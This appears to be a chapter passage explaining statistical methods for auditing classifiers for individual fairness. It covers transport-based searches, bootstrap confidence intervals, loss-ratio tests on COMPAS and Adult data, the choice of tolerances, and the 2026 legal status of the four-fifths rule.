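Xue and colleagues tried their method on the COMPAS data, which contains records of criminal defendants who had received a commercial risk score. They described each defendant by sex, race, whether the charge was a felony, one of three age bands and one of three bands for prior crimes. With two values for race, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 possible inputs. Each can have either label, so there are $K = 144$ possible cases.

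The auditor submits each of the 72 inputs once and computes two losses from each output, one per label. A standard solver then finds the best plan using these losses, the transport costs between cases, the share of the audit data at each case and the budget. The plan has 144², or 20,736, entries, but half are fixed at zero because they would move mass between labels. The remaining 10,368 unknowns make a small problem for a modern solver. The statistical test repeats this optimization for many resampled data sets, but it needs no new queries because only the shares change.

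The auditor hardly needs a solver with the metric that Xue and colleagues chose for COMPAS. They set the distance to zero between defendants who differ only in race or sex, and to infinity between all others, so each case can move only among the four combinations of race and sex. The auditor looks up the four losses for each case and takes the largest. The size of the budget doesn't affect the result, because every permitted move has zero distance.

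The trouble starts when there are more features, because every extra yes/no feature doubles the number of inputs and quadruples the size of the plan:

| Yes/no features | Queries | Unknowns in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.1 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 2.2 trillion |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

The last column overstates the difficulty. Feature combinations that don't appear in the audit data have no mass, so nothing can move from them. The auditor can also solve the dual, which has one unknown, the multiplier $\nu$. For each value of $\nu$, the auditor compares every audit case with every possible input. With 1,000 audit cases and 20 yes/no features, that is about a billion comparisons, which a laptop can handle. The number of queries is harder to reduce. A million may be feasible if the classifier's owner cooperates, but a billion probably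 isn't.

A feature such as income has no finite list of values, so the auditor has to make one by sorting incomes into bands. If the classifier uses exact incomes, the auditor must pick one income to represent each band and will miss any unequal treatment that appears only at other incomes in the band. Narrower bands reduce this problem but require more queries. When a feature already has a finite list of values, the search is exact, which neither of the other methods can guarantee.

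### Searching among the people in the data

Many classifiers for tabular data consist of decision trees, which split people by a series of thresholds, such as income above or below $40,000. A tree's output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so small changes to an input usually don't show which way to move it. Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting*, where they trained fair classifiers by gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the remaining errors. They solved it by letting cases move only to inputs that already occur in the data. They suggested that auditors could use the same search on other tree-based models, such as random forests, but left that for later work.

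For $n$ audit cases, the program is

$$\max_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,[\ell(x_j, y_i) - \ell(x_i, y_i)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} d(x_i,x_j)^2\,\Pi_{ij} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

As before, mass keeps its label when it moves, so person $i$'s mass can move to person $j$'s features even if their labels differ. The auditor needs only $n$ queries, because they can compute the loss under both labels from each output.

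The program has $n^2$ unknowns. Vargo and colleagues trained on up to 36,177 people from the Adult data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. That would mean 1.3 billion unknowns, so they solved the dual instead. One way to do this is bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that contains the right price. The price is too low if the best moves at that price use more than the budget, and too high if they use less. In the earlier example with cases A to D and a budget of 0.03, only A moves at a price of 5, which uses 0.01, so the auditor lowers the price. At 2.8 both A and C move, which uses 0.05, so the auditor raises it. Repeating this brings the price close to 3. Vargo and colleagues found that about 30 evaluations were enough, and 30 halvings reduce a range of 10 to about a hundred-millionth.

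For large data sets, they adjusted the price using small random batches of cases. They say the work in this stage is $O(n)$, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of cases. Each case in a batch has to be compared with all $n$ possible destinations, so this holds if the size and number of batches stay fixed. On Adult they used 100 batches of 200 cases, which took about 720 million comparisons. Recovering the plan afterwards takes $O(n^2)$ work, because it involves finding the best of $n$ destinations for each of the $n$ cases.

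Searching only each case's near neighbours reduces the work to $O(nm)$, where $m$ is the largest number of neighbours that any case has. Vargo and colleagues offer this as a heuristic because they consider distant cases unlikely destinations, but an auditor can make it exact when losses lie between 0 and 1. No move can then gain more than 1, so the penalty for moving farther than $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ exceeds any possible gain. With $\nu = 3$, the auditor can ignore all cases more than 0.58 away.

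Memory can become the limit before running time does. The costs and the losses each fill an $n \times n$ table, and at 40,000 cases each table takes more than 10 gigabytes. The random batches avoid storing these tables because the program can calculate entries as it needs them.

Several destinations may also tie for best, because a metric that ignores sex and race puts many people at distance zero from each other and the classifier often gives them the same output. Vargo and colleagues pick one of the tied destinations at random and move the case's whole mass there. They admit that they don't know how close the result is to the best plan. This hardly affects the audit value, which is computed from the dual without a plan, but the list of affected people can change from run to run, and the random choices may exceed the budget. For COMPAS, which has so few features that ties were very common,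 they used a smoothed version of the program that rewards spreading mass over several destinations.

The search should be fast enough for an auditor. Vargo and colleagues took about 24 minutes to train on the Adult dataset, compared with a little over 3 minutes for ordinary boosting, but their training run included 200 searches, one for each new tree. An auditor with a finished classifier needs only one search.

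The restricted search misses unfairness towards people who are absent from the data. For example, a bank might refuse every self-employed woman but treat everybody else well. If the audit data contain self-employed men but no self-employed women, the men have no bad destination to move to, and the audit value may be zero. Since the restricted search considers only some of the possible destinations, its exact optimum cannot exceed the true audit value for the same data and budget. A large value is therefore still evidence of unequal treatment, but a small one may reflect who happened to be in the sample.

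### How fast the gaps in the data close

Vargo and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/(2d)}$ as the number of data points $n$ grows, where $d$ is a number of dimensions, not the distance. They assume that the probability of finding a person within distance $r$ of any given input is at least some constant times $r^d$, so the data reach everywhere. The volume of a $d$-dimensional ball is also proportional to $r^d$. For example, halving the radius of a three-dimensional ball leaves an eighth of its volume.

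Set the radius to $r = n^{-1/(2d)}$. The probability of landing within $r$ of a given input is then at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$, so among $n$ people one expects at least a constant times $\sqrt{n}$ of them there. The chance that nobody is there falls so quickly that, in a large sample, every ideal destination will almost certainly have a real person within $r$. Sending the mass to that person instead changes the loss by at most $Lr$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with distance. It also changes the transport penalty, by at most $2\nu Dr$, where $D$ is the largest distance between any two inputs. Because the price is at most $L/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the shortfall is at most

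$$n^{-1/(2d)}\left(L + \frac{2LD}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right).$$

There is also the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Reducing the factor $n^{-1/(2d)}$ to 0.1 requires 100 people in one dimension, 10,000 in two and $10^{20}$ in ten. This factor is multiplied by the part in brackets, which is about 25 when $L = 2$, $D = 1$ and the budget is 0.03. In two dimensions, 10,000 people therefore give a bound of 2.5, although the loss in many audits cannot rise by more than 1. The theorem shows that the gaps eventually close, but an auditor can't use it to put a margin of error on a real result.

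The 2 in the exponent comes from using a larger radius in the proof than necessary. A radius of order $(\log n / n)^{1/d}$ is enough to find somebody near every destination, which improves the rate considerably. The rate still depends exponentially on $d$, which Vargo and colleagues rightly call unavoidable. They are hopeful that $d$ will be small in practice, because the metric ignores the sensitive attributes. But for continuous features, $d$ in their assumption counts the directions that the metric still measures, so if the metric ignores three of 40 directions, $d$ is 37.

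A bigger limitation is the assumption that the loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance. It implies that two people at distance zero have the same loss if their labels agree. A classifier that uses sex violates this assumption when the metric ignores sex, and this is the kind of classifier an auditor hopes to catch. Trees with continuous features violate it too, because their outputs jump. Any unequal treatment the search finds in such classifiers is still real, but the theorem does not bound how much the search misses.

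### Following the gradient

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each feature, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With it, an auditor can improve a case's destination by small steps and reach inputs that nobody in the data has. Yurochkin and colleagues combine this search with a running adjustment of the price. Starting from a guess for $\nu$, the auditor repeats three operations:

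1. Draw a small random batch of audit cases.
2. For each case in the batch, look for the input $x$ with the largest loss minus $\nu$ times squared distance.
3. Replace $\nu$ by $\nu - \alpha(\varepsilon - \bar{c})$, or by zero if that is negative, where $\bar{c}$ is the average squared distance moved and $\alpha$ is a step size.

If the batch moved too far, the penalty on movement goes up. With a budget of 0.03, an average transport cost of 0.05 and $\alpha = 10$, it would rise from 3 to 3.2. Once the penalty settles, the auditor runs the search on all the cases to obtain the unfair map.

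Yurochkin and colleagues' training code splits the search for $x$ into two parts. Each case first moves only in the sensitive subspace, the directions that the metric ignores, which uses none of the transport budget. It may then move in every direction. For Adult, they set the step size to 10 in the sensitive subspace and 0.0001 for the full search. They report that too small a step in the sensitive subspace could stop the method from reducing unfairness, while a large one did not seem to hurt.

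The search may not find the best $x$. The update to the dual variable is correct, and the dual is an upper bound, only if it does. Otherwise, the computed minimum over the dual variable is too low. Practitioners usually accept this error when they train a classifier, but it is awkward for a statistical test, because the test's theory has to apply to the number the auditor actually computed.

Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, therefore define the unfair map by the search itself. They fix the price $\nu$ and a stopping time $T$ in advance. A case that starts at $x_0$ with label $y_0$ then follows the path $X(t)$ given by

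$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \nabla_x\big[\ell(X, y_0) - \nu\, d(X, x_0)^2\big], \qquad X(0) = x_0,$$

and its destination is $X(T)$, wherever that may be. Two auditors with the same settings get the same map, up to numerical error, and no one has to prove that it is the best one. Maity and colleagues then summarise the result as a ratio of losses after and before the move, rather than as an increase.

This version sets a fixed penalty per unit of transport instead of a budget. If the destinations were optimal for that penalty, they would also solve the original problem with a budget equal to the amount of transport they used. To compare classifiers at equal budgets, an auditor would have to adjust the penalty for each one.

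A computer follows the path in short straight steps, known as Euler steps. Each one adds the current gradient times a step size:

$$x^{(k)} = x^{(k-1)} + \eta_k \nabla_x\big[\ell(x^{(k-1)}, y_0) - \nu\, d(x^{(k-1)}, x_0)^2\big].$$

Maity and colleagues prove that these points stay within

$$\frac{h\,m\sqrt{p}}{2G}\left(e^{GT} - 1\right)$$

of the true path. Here $h$ is the largest step size, $p$ is the number of features, $m$ limits how quickly the velocity changes along the path, and $G$ limits how quickly the gradient of the whole expression changes from place to place. Halving the step size halves the bound, so the auditor can in principle make the error as small as desired.

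The exponential makes the bound useless for the paper's main experiment. The Adult run used 500 steps of size 0.01, so $T = 5$ in the equation, with a penalty weight of $\nu = 50$. The penalty alone contributes about $2\nu = 100$ to $G$, which gives a factor of $e^{500}$, and that exceeds $10^{200}$. The real error is probably far smaller, because the penalty pulls neighbouring paths together, while the bound is derived as if it pushed them apart.

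These settings also determine what kind of unfairness the search looks for. In the directions that the metric measures, a step size of 0.01 with a penalty weight of 50 cancels the whole distance the case had moved (0.01 × 2 × 50 = 1) and replaces it with 0.01 times the current slope of the loss. The directions that the metric ignores carry no penalty, so movement accumulates over the 500 steps. The search therefore compares people who differ almost only in the sensitive directions. With a step size above 0.02, each step would overshoot the starting point by more than the case had moved away from it, and the path would swing ever more widely unless the loss itself corrected this.

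### Searches that stop too early

Suppose a classifier assigns people who repaid a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ of repaying, where $s$ is a feature that the metric ignores. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. An applicant with $s = 4$ has a loss of 0.018, and a comparable applicant with $s = -4$ has a loss of 4.02. Moving from one to the other uses none of the transport budget, so a complete search would find this large difference.

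But the path starts very slowly because the loss is nearly flat where the classifier is confident and right. Solving the equation shows that $s + e^s$ falls by exactly 1 per unit of time. It starts at 58.6 and reaches 53.6 at $T = 5$, where $s = 3.91$ and the loss is 0.020. The path doesn't reach the applicant at $-4$ until $T = 62.6$, which takes about 6,260 steps of 0.01 instead of 500.

Maity and colleagues varied the number of search steps on the Adult dataset. They rejected the unfair classifiers only once the search was long enough, and they never rejected the classifier trained for individual fairness with Yurochkin and colleagues' method, however long the search ran. They recommend running the search for as long as computing power allows.

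Running the search for longer does not help if it starts on the wrong slope. Suppose the metric ignores age, and the loss on an applicant falls from 0.2 at age 45 to 0.1 at 50, then rises to 0.9 at 60. A search that starts at 45 moves towards younger ages, away from the people the classifier treats worst. The auditor could start several searches from different points, which is sensible but does not guarantee finding the worst case.

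Gradient searches also have trouble with categories. Yurochkin and colleagues encode each category in the Adult dataset as a 0 or a 1, but a gradient search can stop anywhere in between. It might return a value of 0.4 for "husband", which no real person could have. An auditor should round such a result to a possible person, then check the loss and the distance again before reporting unequal treatment. Searches over listed cases or observed inputs don't have this problem.

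### What the auditor needs from the owner

To use gradients, an auditor needs the classifier's parameters or an owner willing to compute the gradients on request. Maity and colleagues acknowledge that their tools therefore best suit internal investigators. An outside auditor could let the owner run the search and then check the points it reaches with ordinary queries. This would confirm any unfairness the owner reports, but it would not reveal whether the owner stopped the search early, and an owner who wants to hide unfairness has an incentive to do so.

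An auditor without access to gradients can estimate them, but this takes many queries. The auditor changes one feature at a time by a small amount and records how the loss changes, which takes one query per feature plus one for the starting point. With the 41 features that Vargo and colleagues used for Adult, 500 steps take 21,000 queries per audit case, and a test set of about 9,000 people takes about 190 million. The classifier must also report its probabilities to enough decimal places to show the effect of each small change. If it returns only "approve" or "refuse", nearly every small change leaves the output the same.

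Searching only the moves that use none of the transport budget often takes fewer queries. In the Adult audit by Maity and colleagues, the metric ignores two directions, one that predicts gender and one that predicts race. An auditor could test a grid with 21 positions along each direction, which takes 441 queries per case and about 4 million for the same test set. The grid would leave out every move that uses some of the budget and miss any unfairness that occurs only between its points. But it can't get stuck at a lower local maximum, as a gradient search can, and it works for tree-based classifiers.

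IBM has released a Python package, inFairness, that implements the gradient version. According to IBM's *inFairness.auditor.sensr_auditor module*, the auditor supplies a neural network written in the machine-learning library PyTorch, along with labelled audit data, a loss, a distance, the number of steps and a step size. The audit function also takes a penalty on distance, but no budget. It therefore runs the kind of search Maity and colleagues describe and does not calculate the FaiTH statistic.

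The software returns the average ratio of the loss after the move to the loss before it, with a lower confidence bound. According to IBM's *Auditors*, if the user sets a threshold, the software also reports whether the model is individually fair. That result depends on the number of steps as well as the threshold, so an auditor who publishes it should report both. Someone who has only query access, or whose classifier is made of trees, cannot use this function as it stands and would have to program one of the other searches.

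## Testing whether the loss increase exceeds a tolerance

An auditor may find that a classifier's average loss can rise by 0.16 on one sample of people. Another sample from the same population might have given 0.15 or 0.17, so the FaiTH statistic only estimates the population's audit value.

When the number of possible cases is finite and nobody in the population has a comparable counterpart with a higher loss, every sample gives a statistic of exactly zero, so chance alone cannot produce a positive one. But hardly any useful classifier has an audit value of zero. For the lender who approves loans strictly by an income cutoff, moving an applicant who would repay from just above the cutoff to just below it uses almost none of the transport budget and raises the loss, although few people would call the cutoff discriminatory. The auditor therefore learns very little from a positive statistic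 until they decide how large an increase to tolerate.

Call that tolerance $\delta$, and let $f_*$ be the shares of the possible cases in the population. Xue and colleagues call a classifier $\delta$-fair if $\psi(f_*) \le \delta$, and they test

$$H_0: \psi(f_*) \le \delta \quad \text{against} \quad H_1: \psi(f_*) > \delta.$$

The auditor rejects $H_0$ only if the data would be unlikely if $H_0$ were true. A false alarm is a rejection when $H_0$ is true, and the auditor fixes its probability $\alpha$ in advance, usually at 5 percent. To hold it at that level, they need to know how much the statistic typically differs from the population value.

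### How the statistic varies between samples

Write $g_i(\nu) = \max_j[\ell_j - \ell_i - \nu c_{ij}]$ for the net gain from the best move of case $i$ at price $\nu$. The dual then reads $\psi(f) = \min_{\nu \ge 0}\{\nu\varepsilon + \sum_i f_i g_i(\nu)\}$. Suppose the audit data are $n$ independent draws from the population, with shares $f_n$. In this notation, with the sign of the transport cost corrected, the limit theorem of Xue and colleagues is

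$$\sqrt{n}\,\{\psi(f_n) - \psi(f_*)\} \;\longrightarrow\; \min_{\nu \in N}\; \sum_i g_i(\nu)\, Z_i .$$

The arrow means that the distribution of the left side approaches that of the right side as $n$ grows. $N$ is the set of solutions to the population dual problem. The $Z_i$ are the sampling errors in the shares, multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$ so that they don't shrink to zero. They follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, variances $f_i(1-f_i)$ and covariances $-f_i f_j$, where $f_i$ is the population share of type $i$. The covariances are negative because, in a sample of fixed size, an extra person of one type means one fewer of the others.

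If only one price is optimal, the right side is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is normal. In the four-case example with a budget of 0.03, the only optimal price is 3. At that price, only A has a positive net gain, which is 0.28. The limit is therefore $0.28\,Z_A$, which has a standard deviation of $0.28 \times \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.12. With 400 people, the FaiTH statistic would typically differ from the true value of 0.16 by about $0.12/\sqrt{400} = 0.006$.

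### The kink at a budget of 0.01

At a budget of 0.01, every Lagrange multiplier from 3 to 10 is optimal. Again only A has a positive net gain, which now falls from 0.28 at a multiplier of 3 to zero at 10. If the sample contains more As than expected, so that $Z_A$ is positive, the minimum is at 10 and the limit is zero. If it contains fewer, the minimum is at 3 and the limit is $0.28\,Z_A$.

This happens because the budget covers moving exactly a quarter of the mass from A. Suppose 110 of 400 people are As, which is 27.5 percent. The auditor can still move only 25 percent, so the statistic stays at 0.10. If there are only 90 As, moving all of them adds 0.09 and leaves 0.001 of the budget. Spending that on C adds another 0.003, at C's lower rate, so the statistic is 0.093. About half of all samples have enough As to give 0.10 and the rest give less, so the distribution is a spike at 0.10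 with the lower half of a normal curve below it.

Near any given point, a differentiable function is approximately linear, so small errors of opposite sign in its inputs produce errors of opposite sign in its value. The audit value at this budget isn't differentiable, because its slope is 0.28 when the share of As falls and zero when it rises (with C making up the difference). A function is directionally differentiable if it has a definite slope in every direction, even if the slopes in opposite directions don't match. Xue and colleagues prove that $\psi$ has a slightly stronger form of this property, due to Hadamard, in which the slope must also be stable when the direction changes slightly. That is enough for a version of the delta method, the standard way to estimate the error in a function's value from the errors in its inputs.

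They also write that the optimal price is ambiguous only when the budget constraint is redundant. The example contradicts this, since raising the budget above 0.01 would still add 3 units of loss per unit of budget. The price is ambiguous when a complete set of moves uses up the budget exactly.

A budget rarely falls exactly on such a point, so a normal limit is usual, as Xue and colleagues say. A nearby kink can still make the normal approximation inaccurate. With a budget of 0.0105, the only optimal multiplier is 3, but the kink occurs when As make up 26.25 percent of the sample, and about a quarter of samples of 400 contain a larger share.

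The paper's own COMPAS audit has no kink. No permitted move uses any of the transport budget, so a defendant's best move doesn't depend on the multiplier on the budget or on anyone else in the data. The FaiTH statistic is then an ordinary average of individual loss increases, and the textbook standard error for an average would have been enough.

Researchers in distributionally robust optimisation often get a normal limiting distribution by shrinking the budget as the data grow. That makes little sense for an auditor, because the budget defines which populations count as comparable, and this does not depend on the sample size.

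### Why the ordinary bootstrap can fail

The limit depends on the population shares, which the auditor doesn't know. Statisticians usually handle this with the bootstrap, which Efron introduced in 1979. The auditor treats the audit data as the population, draws $n$ people from them with replacement, computes the statistic and repeats this many times. The auditor then uses the spread of the results around $\psi(f_n)$ to estimate the spread of $\psi(f_n)$ around $\psi(f_*)$.

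The substitution fails at a kink. For the sample with 110 As out of 400, the statistic falls only when a resample contains fewer than 100 As, which happens about 12 percent of the time. Samples from the real population contain fewer than 100 As almost half the time. Collecting more data does not help. The sample's share of As gets closer to 25 percent, but the random variation between resamples shrinks just as fast, so the kink stays the same number of standard errors away. Xue and colleagues cite a general theorem by Fang and Santos that, when the input errors are normal in the limit, the ordinary bootstrap is consistent if and only if the function is differentiable.

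Because $\psi$ is concave, the ordinary bootstrap fails in a predictable direction. Near a kink, the resampled changes are on the whole too high, which makes both ends of a confidence interval too low. At the lower end, this makes the test cautious, so the auditor misses some unfair classifiers but raises no extra false alarms. The error at the upper end is more worrying. For the sample with 110 As, the ordinary bootstrap puts the upper end of a 95 percent interval at about 0.105, while the correct limit distribution puts it at 0.112. Both are above the true value of 0.10, but the audit value can also fall on both sides of a kink, and then an upper limit that is supposed to be too low in 5 percent of samples may be too low in about 10 percent.

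An auditor can look for trouble by plotting the bootstrap results. Xue and colleagues suggest treating a visibly non-normal shape as a warning.

### Two bootstraps that allow for kinks

The $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap uses smaller resamples:

1. Choose a number $m$ well below $n$. The rule of thumb in the paper is $2\sqrt{n}$, which gives 40 for 400 people and 200 for 10,000.
2. Draw $m$ people from the audit data with replacement and compute their shares $f^*_m$.
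3. Solve the audit problem for these shares and record $\sqrt{m}\,\{\psi(f^*_m) - \psi(f_n)\}$.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, say, several thousand times.

Small resamples vary so much that the sample's own distance from the kink matters less. With 110 As out of 400 and $m = 40$, the share of As falls below 25 percent in about 30 percent of resamples, compared with 12 percent for the ordinary bootstrap. In a sample of 10,000 that is the same number of standard errors from the kink, with $m = 200$, the figure is about 40 percent, compared with 12 percent again for the ordinary bootstrap. The correct figure is just under 50 percent in both cases, so the method improves with more data, though slowly. Xue and colleagues prove that it is consistent if $m$ grows without limit while $m/n$ goes to zero.

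Small resamples can also leave out rare types of people. A type that makes up 2 percent of the audit data is missing from about 45 percent of resamples of size 40, which is a problem if the classifier treats that type badly.

The numerical bootstrap draws no people at all. It perturbs the shares directly:

1. Choose a step $\tau$. The rule of thumb is $n^{-1/4}$, or 0.22 for 400 people and 0.1 for 10,000.
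2. Draw a random vector $Z^*$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and the covariances given above, using $f_n$ in place of $f_*$.
3. If any of the shares in $f_n + \tau Z^*$ is negative, discard the draw and try again.
4. Otherwise solve the audit problem for these shares and record $\{\psi(f_n + \tau Z^*) - \psi(f_n)\}/\tau$.
5. Continue until there are enough recorded values.

Each recorded value is a slope of $\psi$ in a random direction, measured over a step longer than the typical sampling error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The method is consistent if $\tau$ goes to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

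The third step can make this version unworkable. Suppose there are 100 equally common types and 1,600 people, so that $\tau$ is 0.16. Each share then has about a one-in-four chance of turning negative, so practically every draw will contain at least one negative share. The auditor could choose a smaller $\tau$, but as it approaches $1/\sqrt{n}$ the method develops the same fault as the ordinary bootstrap. With many rare types, I expect most auditors to prefer smaller resamples.

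### Confidence intervals and the rejection rule

Let $c^*_q$ be the $q$-th quantile of the recorded values, the number that a fraction $q$ of them do not exceed. The two-sided interval for the audit value runs from $\psi(f_n) - c^*_{1-\alpha/2}/\sqrt{n}$ to $\psi(f_n) - c^*_{\alpha/2}/\sqrt{n}$.

The quantiles describe how far the statistic tends to lie above the true value, so the auditor subtracts them. The high quantile therefore gives the lower end of the interval. In the four-case example with a budget of 0.01, the exact limit distribution has a 97.5 percent quantile of zero and a 2.5 percent quantile of about −0.24. For the sample with 90 As, the interval runs from 0.093 to 0.105.

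Xue and colleagues prove that the interval contains the true value with probability at least $1-\alpha$ in large samples. They call this coverage exact, which is true when the limit distribution has no point masses at the quantiles. In the example, the statistic can never exceed the true value, so the interval can miss on only one side and its coverage is 97.5 percent rather than 95 percent.

For the test, the auditor puts all of $\alpha$ on one side and rejects $H_0$ if

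$$\psi(f_n) - \frac{c^*_{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt{n}} > \delta.$$

The lower limit for the sample with 90 As is again 0.093. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.09 would reject, and one with a tolerance of 0.095 would not, even though the true value of 0.10 is above both. In large samples the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, and with enough data the test detects any excess over $\delta$.

Xue and colleagues state the false-alarm guarantee for all $\delta$-fair populations at once, but their consistency proofs for the bootstraps deal with one fixed population at a time. The sample size needed for the guarantee to hold may therefore depend on how close the population is to a kink. The guarantee also assumes that the auditor chose the metric, budget and tolerance beforehand. An auditor who tries ten budgets and reports the worst result has a much higher chance of a false alarm.

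### The loss-ratio test

Kinks arise because all the cases share one budget. In the test by Maity and colleagues, each case moves on its own. Their gradient search, with a fixed price $\nu$ and stopping time $T$, sends a case $(x_i, y_i)$ to a destination $\Phi(x_i, y_i)$ that does not depend on who else is in the data. The auditor then computes the ratio of the loss after the move to the loss before it,

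$$r_i = \frac{\ell(\Phi(x_i,y_i),\, y_i)}{\ell(x_i, y_i)},$$

and takes the average $S_n$ and the standard deviation $V_n$ of these $n$ ratios. The test statistic is

$$T_n = S_n - z\,\frac{V_n}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The auditor rejects fairness if $T_n$ exceeds $\delta$. Since the search never lowers the loss along its exact path, every ratio is at least 1, and the tolerance has to be above 1 as well.

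$S_n$ is an average of independent terms, so by the central limit theorem $\sqrt{n}\,(S_n - E[r])/V_n$ approaches a standard normal distribution. The two-sided 95 percent interval for $E[r]$ is therefore $S_n \pm 1.96\,V_n/\sqrt{n}$, and no bootstrap is necessary.

Suppose 400 people are split equally among the four cases, the transport penalty is 2.8, and the search finds the best destinations. A and C move, while B and D stay. The ratios are 5, 1, 2.6 and 1, so $S_n$ is 2.4. Their standard deviation is 1.64, so $T_n$ is about 2.27. This exceeds a tolerance of 1.25, so the test rejects.

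The average loss in this example rises from 0.25 to 0.47, a ratio of only 1.88. The average of the individual ratios is higher because it gives more weight to A, whose initial loss was small. This effect can be large. In the earlier example of a search that stops too early, a complete search would raise the loss from 0.018 to 4.02. The ratio is about 221, so one such person in a thousand adds 0.22 to $S_n$. Maity and colleagues acknowledge that small losses inflate the variance and weaken the test, though they don't raise its false-alarm rate in large samples.

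The theorem also assumes that the classifier and the map $\Phi$ are fixed before the audit data are collected. In the Adult audit, Maity and colleagues estimated the metric from the same test data, which makes the ratios depend on one another. The effect is probably small with thousands of people and only two estimated directions, but an auditor can avoid it by estimating the metric on data set aside for that purpose.

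### The error-rate version

Many auditors care more about mistakes than about a smooth loss. Averaging individual ratios won't work for mistakes, because it would mean dividing by zero on every case the classifier gets right. Maity and colleagues instead divide the averages. Their estimate is $A_n/B_n$, where $B_n$ is the error rate on the audit data and $A_n$ is the error rate after the moves. The moves still come from a search on a smooth loss.

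Its standard error follows from the delta method, this time with an ordinary differentiable function. If $J_n$ is the share of people the classifier gets wrong both before and after, their formula simplifies to

$$\tilde{T}_n = \frac{A_n}{B_n} - \frac{z}{B_n^2}\sqrt{\frac{A_n^2 B_n + B_n^2 A_n - 2A_n B_n J_n}{n}}.$$

Suppose the error rate rises from 10 to 15 percent, and the classifier still misclassifies everyone it misclassified before. The ratio of the new error rate to the old one is 1.5. With 1,000 people, $\tilde{T}_n$ is about 1.36, which exceeds a tolerance of 1.25, so the auditor rejects. With only 200 people, $\tilde{T}_n$ is about 1.18, so the auditor doesn't reject at the same tolerance.

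### Two tests of different quantities

The loss-ratio test fixes the transport penalty and the stopping time instead of the transport budget, so it tests a different quantity from the one the FaiTH statistic estimates.

The two tests can disagree even when the destinations are the same. If one classifier's loss rises from 0.001 to 0.01 for everyone, the ratio is 10 and the increase is 0.009. If another's rises from 0.60 to 0.72 for everyone, the ratio is 1.2 and the increase is 0.12. With a tolerance of 1.25 for the ratio and 0.0365 for the increase, the ratio test would reject only the first classifier and the increase test would reject only the second.

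When the destinations are fixed, the ratio is scale-free, which Maity and colleagues list as an advantage. Multiplying the loss by a constant then does not change the hypothesis. But the search balances the loss against the transport penalty, so a larger loss makes longer moves worthwhile. In the four-case example with a penalty weight of 5.5, only A moves, and the average ratio is 2. Doubling all the losses makes C move too, which raises the average to 2.4. An auditor who multiplies the loss by a constant has to multiply the penalty weight by the same constant and divide the stopping time by it to get the same test.

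### Choosing the tolerance

Xue and colleagues say there is no generic recipe for choosing the tolerance $\delta$. For COMPAS they chose 0.0365, the midpoint of various estimates of the share of prisoners in the United States who are innocent. They cite Wikipedia for these estimates. Each error counts as 1 in their audit, so the tolerance allows 3.65 additional errors per hundred defendants. They reason that a risk score's performance should get no worse than the error rate already inherent in the criminal justice system.

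Basing the tolerance on the wrongful conviction rate at least gives it a meaning outside the audit, but the analogy is weak. A wrongful conviction is a mistake about what somebody did, while a risk score predicts what somebody will do. The wrongful conviction rate counts only innocent people in prison, but the audit also counts defendants whom the classifier wrongly marks as safe. The courts' rate is also a level of error, whereas the audit value is an increase over the classifier's existing errors. Finally, it is unclear why the number of innocent people in prison should be a standard of acceptable performance.

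Maity and colleagues took their tolerance of 1.25 from the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines. Under that rule, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The callback rates in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study have a ratio of 0.67, so they would fail. Maity and colleagues invert the fraction and ask that nobody's loss after the move be more than 1.25 times the original.

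Inverting the four-fifths ratio to 1.25 and applying it to refusals or errors changes the standard. Selection rates of 90 and 72 percent just satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the corresponding refusal rates are 10 and 28 percent, a ratio of 2.8. Similarly, a classifier whose accuracy falls from 90 to 72 percent keeps four fifths of its accuracy, but a limit of 1.25 times the original error rate would allow accuracy to fall only to 87.5 percent.

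The wording about each person's loss also doesn't match the test, which concerns an average. If half the people have a ratio of 1 and the other half 1.4, the average is 1.2 and the classifier passes, although half the people exceed the limit. The four-fifths rule also compares the outcomes of whole groups, not of similar people. In the guidelines, a rate below four fifths is a sign of adverse impact that an employer can still justify by showing that the selection procedure is related to the job.

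Neither tolerance accounts for how much movement the auditor allows. The auditor can connect the tolerance to the budget by using the bound $\psi \le L\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from the individual fairness condition. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the label, and the auditor considers a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 acceptable. With a budget of 0.01, they could set $\delta$ to $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. Rejection would then be evidence that the classifier violates the fairness condition with that constant. The auditor still has to justify the 0.5, but it describes how differently the classifier may treat two people. This method doesn't work when the loss counts each error as 1, because such a loss usually has no finite $L$.

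### The legal status of the four-fifths rule

The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) found the guidelines unconstitutional in a June 2026 opinion.

Other agencies have started to act on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the guidelines from its federal hiring regulations. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the change took effect on July 31 and has limited practical impact on private employers. The EEOC intends to rescind its own interpretive guidelines. It projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, in the regulatory agenda described in National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).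 Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December, so the four-fifths rule was still formally in place there, though the agency no longer brings the kind of case the rule was meant for.

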